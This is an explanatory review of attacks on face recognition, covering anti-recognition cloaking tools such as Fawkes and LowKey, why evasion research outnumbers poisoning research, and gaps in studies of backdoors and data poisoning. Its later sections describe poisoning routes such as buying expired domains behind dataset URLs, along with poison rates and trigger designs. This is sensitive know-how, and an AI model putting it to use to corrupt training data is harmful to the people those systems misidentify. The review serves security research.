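*SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), whose team includes several of the people who made Fawkes, groups such tools by the stage of face recognition they disrupt: collecting images, preparing them, training the extractor, building the reference database or matching a new photo.

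When an operator buys a ready-made extractor, Alice's photos have no effect on its training. Cloaking can then protect her only by shifting the features that the extractor computes from her photos in the reference database.

Unlearnable examples, a more general technique, are aimed at the training stage. They add a change that makes a photo useless for training:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{|r_i|\le\varepsilon} L(w;\,x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

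This formula gives the change that lowers the loss most, whereas adversarial training uses the one that raises it most. When the loss on a photo is already low, the network learns little about the face in it. It tends to rely on the added pattern instead, and then does badly on photos without the pattern. This could protect Alice from a network that trains on her photos, but it should do little against a gallery search, because nothing in the formula moves the altered photo's embedding away from that of her real face.

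| Method | Whose photos change | What it corrupts | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Alice's | Mainly a classifier trained on embeddings, but also a network trained from scratch or a gallery | Moves her embedding towards someone else's |
| LowKey | Alice's | The gallery | Moves her embedding away from its original position |
| FoggySight | Other people's | The gallery | Moves their embeddings towards hers |
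| Unlearnable examples | Alice's | The training of a network | Lowers the training loss |

Fawkes, LowKey and FoggySight all use the mathematics of evasion, even though researchers classify them as poisoning. They compute a small change that moves one photo's embedding in an existing extractor, and they rely on that change transferring to the trainer's extractor. Like other transferred attacks, they can fail when the trainer's extractor differs too much from the one used to compute the change.

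### Training on cloaked photos

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested whether cloaking still works against a trainer who responds to it. They used two versions of Fawkes, v0.3 (July 2020) and v1.0 (April 2021), and LowKey, all at their strongest settings.

The main experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. The researchers cloaked 70% of one celebrity's photos, which were the only photos of that person the trainer could collect, and used the rest, unaltered, as probes. The system identified each probe as the person with the closest photo in the gallery. The researchers repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the results.

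In the first test, the trainer could run the cloaking tools but didn't need to know how they worked. This is realistic because Fawkes and LowKey are publicly available. The trainer ran the tools on photos of 265 other celebrities, then fine-tuned an extractor to recognise the clean and cloaked versions as the same person. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the cloaks don't change in response to the model.

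Before this training, the extractor recognised 23% to 45% of the clean photos of people who had cloaked other photos of themselves, compared with 92% for everyone else. Afterwards, cloaking made no difference. ICLR's *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a blog post about the paper, reports an error rate of 5% to 8% for both groups. The extractor also resisted cloaking on PubFig, a second photo collection, although it had not been trained on any PubFig photos.

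Cloaked photos were also easy to detect. A small network trained on photos of 25 people detected 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained on photos cloaked with Fawkes alone worked equally well on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey alone detected only 44% of photos cloaked with Fawkes. Someone training a face recognition model could use a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that the police might take an interest in people who cloak their photos.

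*Oriole* (2021) had already suggested that Fawkes might be vulnerable to an adversary with full access to the model. These results show that a trainer can defeat Fawkes with much less access.

### Waiting for a better extractor

The second trainer knows nothing about cloaking and replaces the extractor when a better one appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this trainer "oblivious". They tested seven extractors, in the order that the parts needed to build them became public.

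Fawkes v0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only one extractor, the one its makers had used to design the cloaks. Version 1.0 completely defeated Celeb1M, the extractor it targeted, and also worked on FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace. But it failed against MagFace, which appeared in March 2021, a month before v1.0 was released.

LowKey also worked against MagFace. It failed only against extractors based on CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. The table compares how often each extractor recognised a person in a clean photo when their posted photos were clean and when they were cloaked.

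| Extractor | Cloaking tool | Posted photos clean | Posted photos cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Fawkes and LowKey | 92% | 23–45% |
| WebFace, trained on cloaked photos | Fawkes and LowKey | 92–95% | 92–95% |
| CLIP, as released | LowKey | 83% | 71% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | LowKey | 92% | 84% |

The CLIP result is weaker evidence for waiting than the MagFace result. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on faces in the usual way, it recognised more than 95% of clean photos but lost most of its resistance to cloaking. They recovered that resistance by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which lowered accuracy to 92%. A trainer who knew nothing about cloaking would have had little reason to accept that loss, and might have chosen MagFace, which was 96.6% accurate but vulnerable to LowKey.

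Radiya-Dixit and colleagues offer a way to avoid the tradeoff by running MagFace first and switching to the more robust extractor only when MagFace finds no close match. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean photos needed both extractors, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. It would be easy to deploy, but an operator would probably do so only after hearing about cloaking.

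They also looked for the same pattern outside face recognition by altering images of everyday objects to fool four image classifiers available in 2015, then trying the images on later models. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. The paper calls the attack "near-ineffective" against later models, which is an exaggeration, since the 2020 model classified 83% of the unaltered images correctly. But the attack became much less effective within five years, and a cloaked photo may have to protect someone for much longer than that.

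### The trainer moves last

In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker has the advantage of acting after the operator installs the system. Bob can study it and design new glasses whenever it changes. With cloaking, Alice must alter her photo before a trainer copies it. She can't change the cloak on that copy afterward, but the trainer can process it with any extractor developed later.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with many rounds. In each round, Alice posts new photos and the trainer adds them to the old ones. Suppose that in 2020 she cloaks her photos well enough to defeat every existing extractor, and that in 2021 a new extractor reads them correctly. She can use a stronger tool on her new photos, but the trainer can ignore those and match her against the photos from 2020 for as long as she looks roughly the same, which may be a decade or more.

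The researchers cloaked half of a person's photos with Fawkes v0.3 and half with v1.0. Celeb1M had failed on every clean photo when all the cloaking was done with v1.0, but it failed on only 6% with the mixture, because the v0.3 photos gave it enough usable references. People who had already posted photos cloaked with v0.3 therefore couldn't regain their privacy by updating the software.

Even a perfect cloak would not help someone whose clean photos are already online. A single clean photo can be enough to identify them when a system matches each probe to the closest stored embedding. In the toy example, one clean photo at 0 degrees is 20 degrees from the street photo, no matter how many cloaked photos lie at 150 degrees. A trainer could avoid both cloaks and decoys by using only photos posted before the tools existed.

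Clean photos of Alice also come from sources where she can't cloak them. Wenger, Shan and colleagues note that the FBI can search driver's licence photos from many US states, and that US border officials add pictures of arriving foreign travellers to a larger government database. Fawkes's creators never claimed to address this. According to UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those the police use.

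One possible defence against the first kind of trainer is to make each user's cloak depend on a secret, so that training on one person's cloaked photos doesn't help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem and point out that it wouldn't stop a trainer who waits.

In the experiments, only one person at a time used cloaking, and the photos came from curated collections, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. Other conditions favoured the cloaking tools. Every photo that the trainer had of the person was cloaked, and only the closest match counted. The faces were also already aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to survive an unknown system's own cropping and alignment. These details affect how quickly a particular cloak fails, but the argument about who moves last doesn't depend on them.

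### What the tools' makers say

The makers of Fawkes anticipated part of this criticism in their 2020 paper. They wrote that a later workaround could expose photos people had already cloaked, and that they were "under no illusion" that the system was future-proof. But they expected cloaking to evolve and keep pace with commercial systems. Ben Zhao, one of the paper's authors, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected only short-term countermeasures and thought tools like Fawkes would remain important in the long run.

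According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes researchers reported in early 2021 that Microsoft's service appeared to have adapted to Fawkes, and they quickly updated the tool. Such an update protects photos that people cloak afterwards, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main point is that it can't repair those a trainer has already copied.

The criticism applies even if these tools are meant only for systems that operate at scale and don't single out the user, because neither trainer in the experiments singled anyone out. Each improved a single extractor and applied it to everybody. Wenger, Shan and colleagues assume this limited purpose in their December 2021 taxonomy, which is reasonable, because someone determined to find one person has easier methods, such as hiring a private investigator.

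Many people could be affected. BGR reports more than 500,000 downloads of Fawkes by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by early May 2022, the last figure the researchers published. Most of the first 500,000 would have been of versions older than v1.0. Download counts don't measure how many people posted cloaked photos, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that some users shared pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Fawkes may have reduced those users' privacy.

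The same objection applies to newer photo filters, such as those from the AuraMask project. A high score against current extractors would show that a filter works now, but a posted photo also has to withstand extractors that don't exist yet. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition instead. The ICLR post also calls legislation the more promising solution, but argues that a technical stopgap would still be useful because laws take time and differ between countries.

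## Why evasion studies outnumber poisoning studies

Apart from work on cloaking, most research on attacking face recognition studies how someone can manipulate the probe rather than the training data or the gallery. Surveys of the field suggest the same pattern, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate because each survey counts something different.

### What the surveys count

The broadest count comes from the Alan Turing Institute's *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023). The researchers searched for papers published from 2018 to 2021, using 104 keywords drawn from known threats, and got about 22,000 results. Removing duplicates left nearly 16,000, and filtering out unrelated subjects such as power grids left about 3,500. They then read titles and abstracts, which cut the list to 393 papers and finally to 233.

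One classification divides the attacks into five groups, according to whether the target was the camera's input, the stored templates, the model, the hardware, or the transmission and storage of data. Presentation attacks, which target the input, were the largest group. The ratio of evasion to poisoning is harder to find because the "model" group combines poisoning, backdoors and evasion with attempts to reconstruct training photos from a model's outputs.

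The other groups also mix evasion and poisoning. Maple and colleagues count an adversarial sticker worn on the head as a presentation attack, although it works by evasion. The same group includes a proposal to flood a dataset with poor-quality reference photos, which is closer to poisoning. Their search also accepted at most 100 records per keyword, so a keyword that matched 5,000 papers could contribute no more than one that matched 100. The size of each group therefore depends partly on how many keywords it had.

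*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) allows a more direct comparison for the earlier years. Only one of the 16 entries in its main table is a poisoning attack, which Garofalo and colleagues carried out on a classifier fitted to FaceNet embeddings. The table lists it under "de-identification", beside tools that alter photos to protect people's privacy, although the attack was meant to make an authentication system fail. None of the survey's four categories was meant for poisoning.

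The 15 to 1 ratio isn't decisive, because the survey set out to review adversarial images and was bound to find mostly evasion. The table leaves out the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on self-updating references and the 2017 sunglasses backdoor by Chen, Liu and colleagues. It probably leaves out some evasion papers too.

Later surveys are narrower still. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues covers only physical adversarial attacks. In a survey published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, Kilany and Mahfouz define poisoning in two sentences and then concentrate on altered test images. They list three ways to attack a face verification system (spoofing, adversarial perturbation and digital manipulation of faces), all of which happen at test time. They also call evasion the most common attack "performed during production", which is nearly true by definition because attackers poison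 training data before a system goes into production.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses* (2024), by Le Roux and three co-authors, is 36 journal pages long and covers only attacks and defences that researchers have demonstrated on face recognition networks. The literature on poisoning is therefore not tiny, but a survey limited to backdoors can't show how it compares in size with the literature on evasion.

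Vakhshiteh and colleagues, like Kilany and Mahfouz, print a graph of the rapidly growing number of papers on adversarial examples as evidence of the subject's appeal. Neither graph has a line for poisoning, so they don't show the ratio of evasion to poisoning studies either.

### How definitions change the ratio

If evasion means any attack on the probe, it includes holding up a photo of Alice, replaying a video and wearing a silicone mask, and almost all of the largest group in the Turing review counts as evasion. If it means only calculated changes, such as altered pixels and adversarial glasses, most of that group drops out. The gap between evasion and poisoning would then be much smaller, though its size can't be calculated from the five groups.

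Cloaking affects the other side of the ratio, because researchers usually classify it as poisoning even though it uses the mathematics of evasion.

The ratio of evasion to poisoning studies depends partly on how we classify two privacy tools in the table by Vakhshiteh and colleagues. One changes a photo so that a face classifier misidentifies it while the photo still looks natural. The other produces photos that an "enemy" system misreads and a "friend" system reads correctly. The designers tested both on classifiers that were already trained, which makes them evasion. But a person might well use such a tool on photos before posting them, as with Fawkes. If we therefore count both as poisoning, the ratio falls from 15:1 to 13:3.

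That is still more than four to one, so evasion studies outnumber poisoning studies even after a fairly generous reclassification. But 16 entries chosen for a survey of adversarial images are a poor basis for estimating the size of the imbalance. A better count would come from running the same search for both kinds of attack without a cap, then sorting the papers by whether the attacker changes the probe, the gallery or the training data.

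### Attacking a model is cheaper than training one

Cost is the most obvious explanation. An evasion study can begin with a network that somebody else has trained, and each attack then takes only a few gradient steps. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give a common rule for the number of steps:

$$\text{steps} = \min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change on the 0–255 brightness scale. At the usual limit of 8, the rule gives 10 gradient steps per photo.

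Researchers who study training-time poisoning have to retrain a network for every combination of trigger, labels and poison rate. Le Roux and colleagues trained their clean extractors for 120 passes through MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million images, and each poisoned extractor for 70 more. They used four Nvidia H100s, which are among the more expensive processors for this work.

We can compare the two by counting how many times a network processes an image. The table combines these schedules with Tong and colleagues' 40-step attack in *FACESEC* and Dong and colleagues' largest query test.

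| Experiment | Images processed |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack on 1,000 photos, 10 steps each | 10,000 |
| Gradient attack on 1,000 photos, 40 steps each | 40,000 |
| Query attack on 500 pairs, 100,000 queries each | 50 million |
| One poisoned extractor, 70 passes | 408 million |
| One clean extractor, 120 passes | 699 million |
| Twelve poisoned versions of MobileFaceNet | 4.9 billion |

The last row shows the number of poisoned MobileFaceNet extractors in the main results of Le Roux and colleagues, who also tested four other architectures. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and a query skips the gradient calculation, which is most of the computation, but the gap is far too large for these differences to matter. With the compute needed for one poisoned extractor, a researcher could run the 10-step attack on about 40 million photos.

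Evasion studies also produce more results for the same effort. Attacking 1,000 photos produces 1,000 outcomes, while training one poisoned network produces only one backdoor, however many photos the researcher tests it on. To find out how reliably a poisoning method works, researchers have to train several networks under the same conditions. In the MobileFaceNet experiments, the attack did slightly better at a poison rate of 0.0005 than at 0.001, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

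The schedules are documented, but their effect on what researchers choose to study is mostly an inference. The closest to direct evidence comes from Le Roux and colleagues, who say they poisoned only one network at a time because of the number of possible combinations. They had already covered more than 400 system configurations. Scale limited this one poisoning study, but that doesn't show that anyone abandoned poisoning to study evasion instead.

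Research on antispoofers and face detectors suggests that the computation required doesn't fully explain why there are fewer poisoning studies. Poisoning an antispoofer takes less computation than poisoning an extractor. Le Roux and colleagues trained their antispoofers for only 20 passes, on an older type of processor, yet they describe earlier backdoor attacks on antispoofers as rare. They also report that nobody had studied backdoors in face detectors until recently.

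Gallery poisoning is an even better test of whether training is the main obstacle, because it requires no training of the extractor. Lovisotto and colleagues computed their coloured glasses much as one would for an evasion attack, and FIBA and UniID also work on unmodified extractors. If training were the main obstacle, attacks on the gallery should be about as common as attacks on the probe. None of the surveys counts them separately, but there is little sign that gallery attacks are that common.

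### Shared models and tools

Evasion researchers also benefit from using the same targets. Vakhshiteh and colleagues name ten face recognition models that attackers commonly use, including FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace. By their descriptions, at least five of the 15 evasion entries attacked FaceNet. Two teams separately attacked the same public ArcFace model with printed stickers. Someone starting a new project can download the same model, use a familiar set of photos such as LFW and try to beat an earlier result.

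Some of the entries make evasion studies easier still. Advbox is a software toolbox that generates adversarial examples for networks built in six programming frameworks, and it supports attacks on face recognition. Another team altered pairs of photos from LFW to fool commercial services and published the altered photos, so other researchers can test a system without computing an attack themselves.

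Poisoning researchers had less to reuse. To test complete systems, Le Roux and colleagues assembled their own benchmark of 4,096 images of 256 people, half live and half spoofed. They also had to invent a measure of success, the survival rate.

The reuse of models and photos is well documented, but the claim that it produced the imbalance is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt that it explains much. Public weights help poisoners too, since fine-tuning a downloaded network takes much less computation than training a new one. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues did this when they tested everyday objects as triggers. Evasion research is also less standardised than it may look. Vakhshiteh and colleagues complain that the variety of datasets and target models makes attacks hard to compare.

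### Evasion carries over to embeddings more easily

The move from closed-set to open-set models probably widened the gap. Most attack methods began with ordinary image classifiers, and face researchers adapted them. To adapt an evasion attack to an open-set system, the attacker only has to replace the gradient of the loss for a label with the gradient of the distance between two embeddings. Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe a 2019 example by Zhong and Deng. Its two versions are the familiar one-step and repeated gradient-sign attacks, with the distance between the embeddings of two photos in place of the usual loss.

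A backdoor is harder to adapt to an open-set system, because the standard method links a trigger to a label and an open-set system discards the labels. Le Roux and colleagues cite only one earlier paper that planted an All-to-One backdoor in extractors trained with margin-based losses. Voth and colleagues presented that paper in 2025, eight years after the sunglasses backdoor.

Someone who wanted to study modern face recognition could therefore adapt an evasion attack with little effort, but would have to design a new poisoning attack. This explanation for the imbalance is an inference from the dates and the methods, and does not appear in any survey. It fits the complaint by Le Roux and colleagues that most earlier backdoor studies used closed-set classifiers, which engineers had largely stopped deploying. It doesn't explain why gallery poisoning is uncommon, because those attacks already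 work with embeddings.

### A field that was already studying the camera

Biometrics researchers worried about fake fingerprints and printed faces long before anyone attacked a deep network. Their work produced a shared vocabulary and, in 2016, an international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-1. It defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device intended to interfere with the system's operation. A researcher who built a better mask or mask detector had an established problem to work on and an existing audience.

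Maple and colleagues describe nine points of vulnerability from the standard, only one of which is at the sensor. They attribute the broad interest in that point to its convenience, since an attacker can easily make a fake face and show it to the camera without knowing how the system works inside. This is the most direct explanation in any of the surveys, but it is their judgement and they don't test it.

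They also describe two older lists of attack points, one from IBM in 2001 with eight points and one from NIST in 2015 with 11. All three lists include tampering with stored references, which covers gallery poisoning, but none includes the training data. The closest entries cover replacing the feature extraction software or hiding a backdoor in the matching software. An engineer who used one of these lists to plan a security review could check every point without asking where the extractor's training photos came from.

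The spoofing tradition can explain the many papers on photos, replays and masks. It explains less well the many papers on adversarial pixel changes, which came from machine learning. Vakhshiteh and colleagues date the first adversarial examples for neural networks to 2013. Biggio and colleagues had published their poisoning attack on face references the year before, but other researchers took up poisoning more slowly.

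### Who can reach the target

An outsider can walk up to a camera or upload a photo much more easily than they can alter a developer's training set. Maple and colleagues' table of the resources attacks need reflects this difference. Presentation attacks come from outside the organisation, take little technical skill and use equipment such as printers, while attacks on the model may come from outside or inside and take more skill. If researchers prefer to study attacks that seem plausible, they will study attacks at the camera more often.

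This is a good reason for a security team to look at the camera first, but it explains researchers' choices less convincingly, because many evasion studies assume access that real attackers rarely have. In the table by Vakhshiteh and colleagues, 10 of the 15 evasion entries give the attacker full knowledge of the model in at least some tests. Kilany and Mahfouz acknowledge that real attackers may not have this knowledge, since developers don't usually publish their models' parameters. A researcher who assumes that Bob has stolen the weights of a bank's extractor could equally assume that he has added 3,000 photos to its training set.

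Ease of access therefore probably explains the interest in printed photos and masks better than the interest in invisible pixel changes. Researchers more likely studied pixel changes because they could download a model to work with.

### Withdrawn datasets

Poisoning studies also require a large collection of faces, and some of the best-known collections are no longer officially available. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, and the University of Washington later stopped distributing MegaFace. Evasion can be studied with a few hundred test photos, so these withdrawals should affect evasion studies less.

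However, the timing doesn't fit, because most of the entries in the 2020 table date from 2019 or earlier, when researchers could still download both collections, and the table already has 15 evasion attacks for every poisoning attack. The data also remained available after the withdrawals. Le Roux and colleagues obtained MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, through a public software library for experiments published in 2025 and 2026. The withdrawals may have discouraged researchers who were concerned about consent or needed approval from an ethics board. This is a plausible guess, but at most it would explain why the gap has persisted.

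### What practitioners worry about

People who run machine learning systems don't necessarily share researchers' priorities. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). When they asked which attack would affect the organisation most, poisoning was the most common answer.

This is the best-known evidence that research and industry were looking at different problems, but it is six years old and wasn't about face recognition. The organisations came from many industries. A company that retrains its models on customers' data has good reason to fear poisoning, whereas an office that buys a finished face recognition system may never see a training photo. The office still depends on the vendor's data, so it could be vulnerable to poisoning even if it isn't concerned about it.

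The AdvColor paper includes a more recent survey of 40 people in industry, which is more relevant to faces. But the survey mainly compared attacks that make visible changes with attacks that make tiny ones, so it doesn't show how they would have ranked poisoning.

Interviews like these also reflect what organisations fear more than what they have experienced. An organisation may name poisoning because it has suffered an attack, has read about one, or knows that it cannot check its data. The last reason would still be worth taking seriously.

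### Whether the number of papers tracks risk

Maple and colleagues come close to treating the number of papers on a threat as a measure of its danger. They call presentation and model threats the most persistent "and therefore most important", and conclude from their count of publications that attackers mostly target face recognition systems at the presentation stage. But even a large number of papers on an attack, such as wearing a silicone mask, doesn't show that anyone has used it outside research.

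The largest body of research concerns attacks that the reviewers consider among the least harmful. They rate the severity of presentation attacks as low, attacks on the model as medium, and attacks on transmission and storage as high. These ratings are only judgements and aren't entirely consistent. For example, the text describes insiders as particularly dangerous, but a table rates their severity as low.

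The larger number of evasion studies may be justified, because risk depends on how often an attack happens as well as on how much harm it does. Anyone can try an attack with a printed photo or a replayed video, which is cheap and requires no knowledge of the system, so it makes sense that many people study these attacks. The number of papers about them may be a fair guide to their risk. It is a much worse guide to the risk of pixel changes computed with stolen weights, which are a popular topic at least partly because they are easy to study.

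Poisoning is the hardest to judge. A person who fools a camera leaves a picture behind, and a false match may be discovered when the person being impersonated complains. A poisoned extractor can pass its ordinary accuracy tests and work normally for everyone who doesn't show the trigger. Few organisations would notice one, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't happen. The potential harm also differs in kind, since a vendor may sell the same extractor to hundreds of customers.

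Some of the neglect may be reasonable, however. An attacker with an inside accomplice gains little from poisoning an extractor, since FIBA did about as well without it in tests of complete systems. Poisoning makes more sense for a dishonest supplier, who already controls the data and can benefit from every system that uses the model. A review by Maple and colleagues raises a similar concern. Although it mostly covers presentation attacks, one of its three main findings is that corrupted public datasets and pre-trained models could cause severe damage.

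## What poisoning research has not yet tested

Most experiments on training-time poisoning begin with the poison already in the training set. The researchers choose a poison rate, alter that share of the photos and measure what the network learns. The results show what an attacker with access to the data could do, but not how the attacker would get that access or whether the poison would still work after the developer prepared the photos.

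### Could poison reach a real training set?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured one way to poison training data, which is to buy expired domain names. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses with a name or caption for each, and every developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy it and decide what the listed addresses on that domain return.

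The researchers checked ten collections that existed at the time, including three of faces. The table shows how much of each face collection was on expired domains, and how much someone could have controlled by spending $1,000 on those domains. The last column gives the second share as a number of images.

| Collection | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | As a number of images |
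|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

All three shares exceed 0.05%, the lowest poison rate at which Le Roux and colleagues planted a working backdoor in an open-set extractor, but the attack is harder than this comparison suggests. In the 0.05% test, all 2,900 poisoned images carried the same name. Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures but not the names attached to them, and those names are only of people the old website showed. FaceScrub covers 530 people, so 600 images spread evenly would be about one per name. Le Roux and colleagues also created backdoors with poison scattered across many names, but at a poison rate of 5%, about eight times the largest share in the table.

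The figures date from 2022 and 2023. A purchase would affect only people who downloaded the photos afterwards. Carlini and colleagues searched two collections of captioned images for signs that anyone had used this route and found none, but they didn't search the face collections.

A developer can block this kind of poisoning by checking each downloaded file against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. FaceScrub and PubFig publish hashes, but VGG Face does not. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for FaceScrub and the six for PubFig, and only one in each six could check the hashes.

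Strict checking also discards harmless photos that a website has resized or compressed. In one collection of 3.3 million captioned images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A developer who lost more than half of the available photos might be tempted to switch the check off.

### Data from suppliers, downloaded weights and synthetic faces

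Attackers can't use expired domains to poison a dataset distributed as a finished package of images. MS1MV2, the training set that Le Roux and colleagues used, is one such dataset and comes with a public software library. To poison it, an attacker would have to be one of the people who assemble, clean or redistribute it, or break into a place where those people store it. Checking a hash can confirm that a copy matches the version its publisher released, but not that the released version was clean.

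The same limit applies to photos that a company buys. A dishonest supplier controls both the images and the labels and can alter a large share of them. Wahida and colleagues note that the curator of a dataset may be the attacker. Carlini and colleagues could measure the exposure of public collections because anyone can read their lists of addresses. Outsiders can't inspect a private collection this way, so its exposure is much harder to estimate.

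Developers can skip most of the data collection by downloading a network that someone else has trained. The published weights don't include the training photos, so developers can't inspect them, and the uploader may not know where all the training data came from. If the network contains a backdoor, every system built on it starts with one. Whether the backdoor lasts depends on what the developer does next, but few face recognition experiments have tested poisoned models after these later steps.

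Training an extractor on computer-generated faces would avoid both expired domains and photo suppliers, but an attacker could have poisoned the photos used to train the generator. A rare trigger might disappear because the generator seldom reproduces it, but a common object such as sunglasses would probably appear in many generated faces. To plant a poison-label backdoor, the trigger would also have to appear with the wrong identity, and there is no reason to expect a generator that creates new people to repeat the attacker's labels. This suggests that generated faces would carry less poison than the generator's training photos, but that is an inference. To test it directly, researchers could poison a generator's training photos, train an extractor on the generated faces and check it for the backdoor.

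### Would cleaning remove the poison?

Before training on a large collection of faces, developers usually remove duplicate photos and try to correct wrong names. They do this to remove accidental errors, but the same steps might also remove poison.

Deduplication would probably catch only the crudest attacks. One attack in the 2017 sunglasses study by Chen and colleagues used five near-copies of a single photo, which a duplicate search should find easily. In an All-to-One attack, the poisoned photos show many different people, and only the trigger repeats. A search that compares whole images is unlikely to treat photos of two different people with the same small patch as duplicates.

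Identity cleaning is more promising. A typical method computes an embedding for every photo under a name and discards those that lie far from the rest. Suppose an attacker adds 2,900 photos of strangers, each containing a trigger, to Alice's 68 genuine photos. A clean extractor would give the strangers' photos embeddings that point in many different directions, so Alice's photos would form the only tight group. The attack would fail whether the cleaner kept that group and removed nearly all the poison or discarded every photo under Alice's name.

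There are three ways this could fail:

- The extractor used for cleaning might have learned from the same poisoned collection, in which case the strangers could form the tightest group.
- A trigger that covers much of the face, like the pattern in FIBA, can make strangers look alike even to a clean extractor.
- Clean-label photos of Alice really do show Alice, so they would pass.

Le Roux and colleagues added their poison to MS1MV2 after other people had cleaned it, so their results don't show whether poisoned photos survive cleaning. Their success rates apply to an attacker who can alter the data after that step, such as someone who redistributes a cleaned copy. The rates may be much too high for someone who posts altered photos online and waits for a developer to collect them. Researchers could measure the difference by poisoning a raw collection, cleaning it with the usual tools and counting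 how many poisoned photos remain. This would take much less computation than most poisoning experiments, since it doesn't require training a new extractor.

### Larger training sets and fewer poisoned photos

The main studies of poisoned face recognition, including those from 2025 and 2026, leave several practical questions open. No one can be sure that the missing experiments haven't been done elsewhere, because the literature on attacks against machine learning is so large. NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 references between 2021 and July 2024.

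Poisoning research has not yet tested how an attack scales with the size of the training set. Le Roux and colleagues used 5.8 million images, and a large developer might have ten times as many. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned images, 2,900 would still be enough in a set of 58 million. If it needs a fixed share, the attacker would have to add 29,000.

Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the extractor forgets the trigger when too many batches pass without it. This would support the view that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training images, since with their batch size, 2,900 poisoned images among 58 million would put one in only about every 20th batch. A result from Carlini and colleagues suggests otherwise. They replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images with poisoned ones and used the set to train OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions. The model misclassified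 a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though a poisoned image appeared only once in about 130 batches.

Making a model misclassify one picture is probably easier than teaching it a trigger that works on any face, so the OpenCLIP result doesn't show that 2,900 images would be enough. Researchers could get a better answer without a huge training set by keeping the number of poisoned images at 2,900 and training on one, three and six million images in turn. If the attack succeeded equally often each time, the number of poisoned images would matter more than their share of the training set.

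Clean-label attacks at low poison rates are another gap. Dao and colleagues altered only 5% of one person's photos, but they attacked a closed-set model. Le Roux and colleagues used a rate of 30% on open-set extractors, and the lowest rate at which *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* reports success is 50% of the live photos. A useful next study would apply the stronger closed-set methods to an open-set extractor and reduce the number of altered photos until the attack failed.

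Which defences are worth building depends partly on how many photos of one person a clean-label attack on an open-set extractor needs. If it needs hundreds, capping the images per identity and checking for wrong names might stop most data-only attackers, but neither would help if 20 are enough.

### Errors that need no trigger

Poisoning can also cause errors that occur without the trigger a backdoor needs. NIST calls this targeted poisoning when it affects a few chosen inputs. In face recognition, an attacker might want the extractor to confuse Alice with Bob without either of them wearing anything unusual.

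*Facial Misrecognition Systems* achieved this by editing a network's weights. The OpenCLIP experiment did something similar through data alone, but only for a single picture. Neither shows whether an attacker who controls only the data could make an open-set extractor confuse two people in new photos. The simplest test would be to file some photos of Bob under Alice's name and measure how similar Bob's and Alice's embeddings became. A harder test would use two people who were not in the training data. The attacker would then have to change how the network treats the features that distinguish them, probably without affecting everyone who shares those features.

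The first version happens by accident whenever a collection contains wrong names. Researchers could therefore learn from ordinary labelling errors by checking whether extractors have more trouble telling two people apart when their photos are mixed up in a public collection.

An attacker could also poison a model to make it less accurate for a whole group of people who share certain features, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, but larger groups require more poisoned samples. Researchers have demonstrated the attack on text, tabular data and images. The main face poisoning studies test impersonation and don't try to raise the error rate for one demographic group.

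Such an attack could do harm without the attacker approaching a camera. Gates and phones would reject members of the group more often, or police searches would return them by mistake more often. Developers might blame an unbalanced training set, which can cause similar differences without any attack. An experiment should therefore include a control model trained on unbalanced but unpoisoned data, and test whether an investigator could distinguish it from the poisoned model.

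### Whether a backdoor survives more training

A company that downloads an extractor often fine-tunes it on its own photos. Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned clean extractors on poisoned data rather than backdoored extractors on clean data, so their results don't show whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

There is a hint that fine-tuning might remove the backdoor, since the extractors in the pruning tests unlearned it by batch 3,000. But a network changes quickly early in training, and developers usually fine-tune a finished network with much smaller steps. A backdoor that fades within 3,000 batches early in training could therefore last much longer during fine-tuning.

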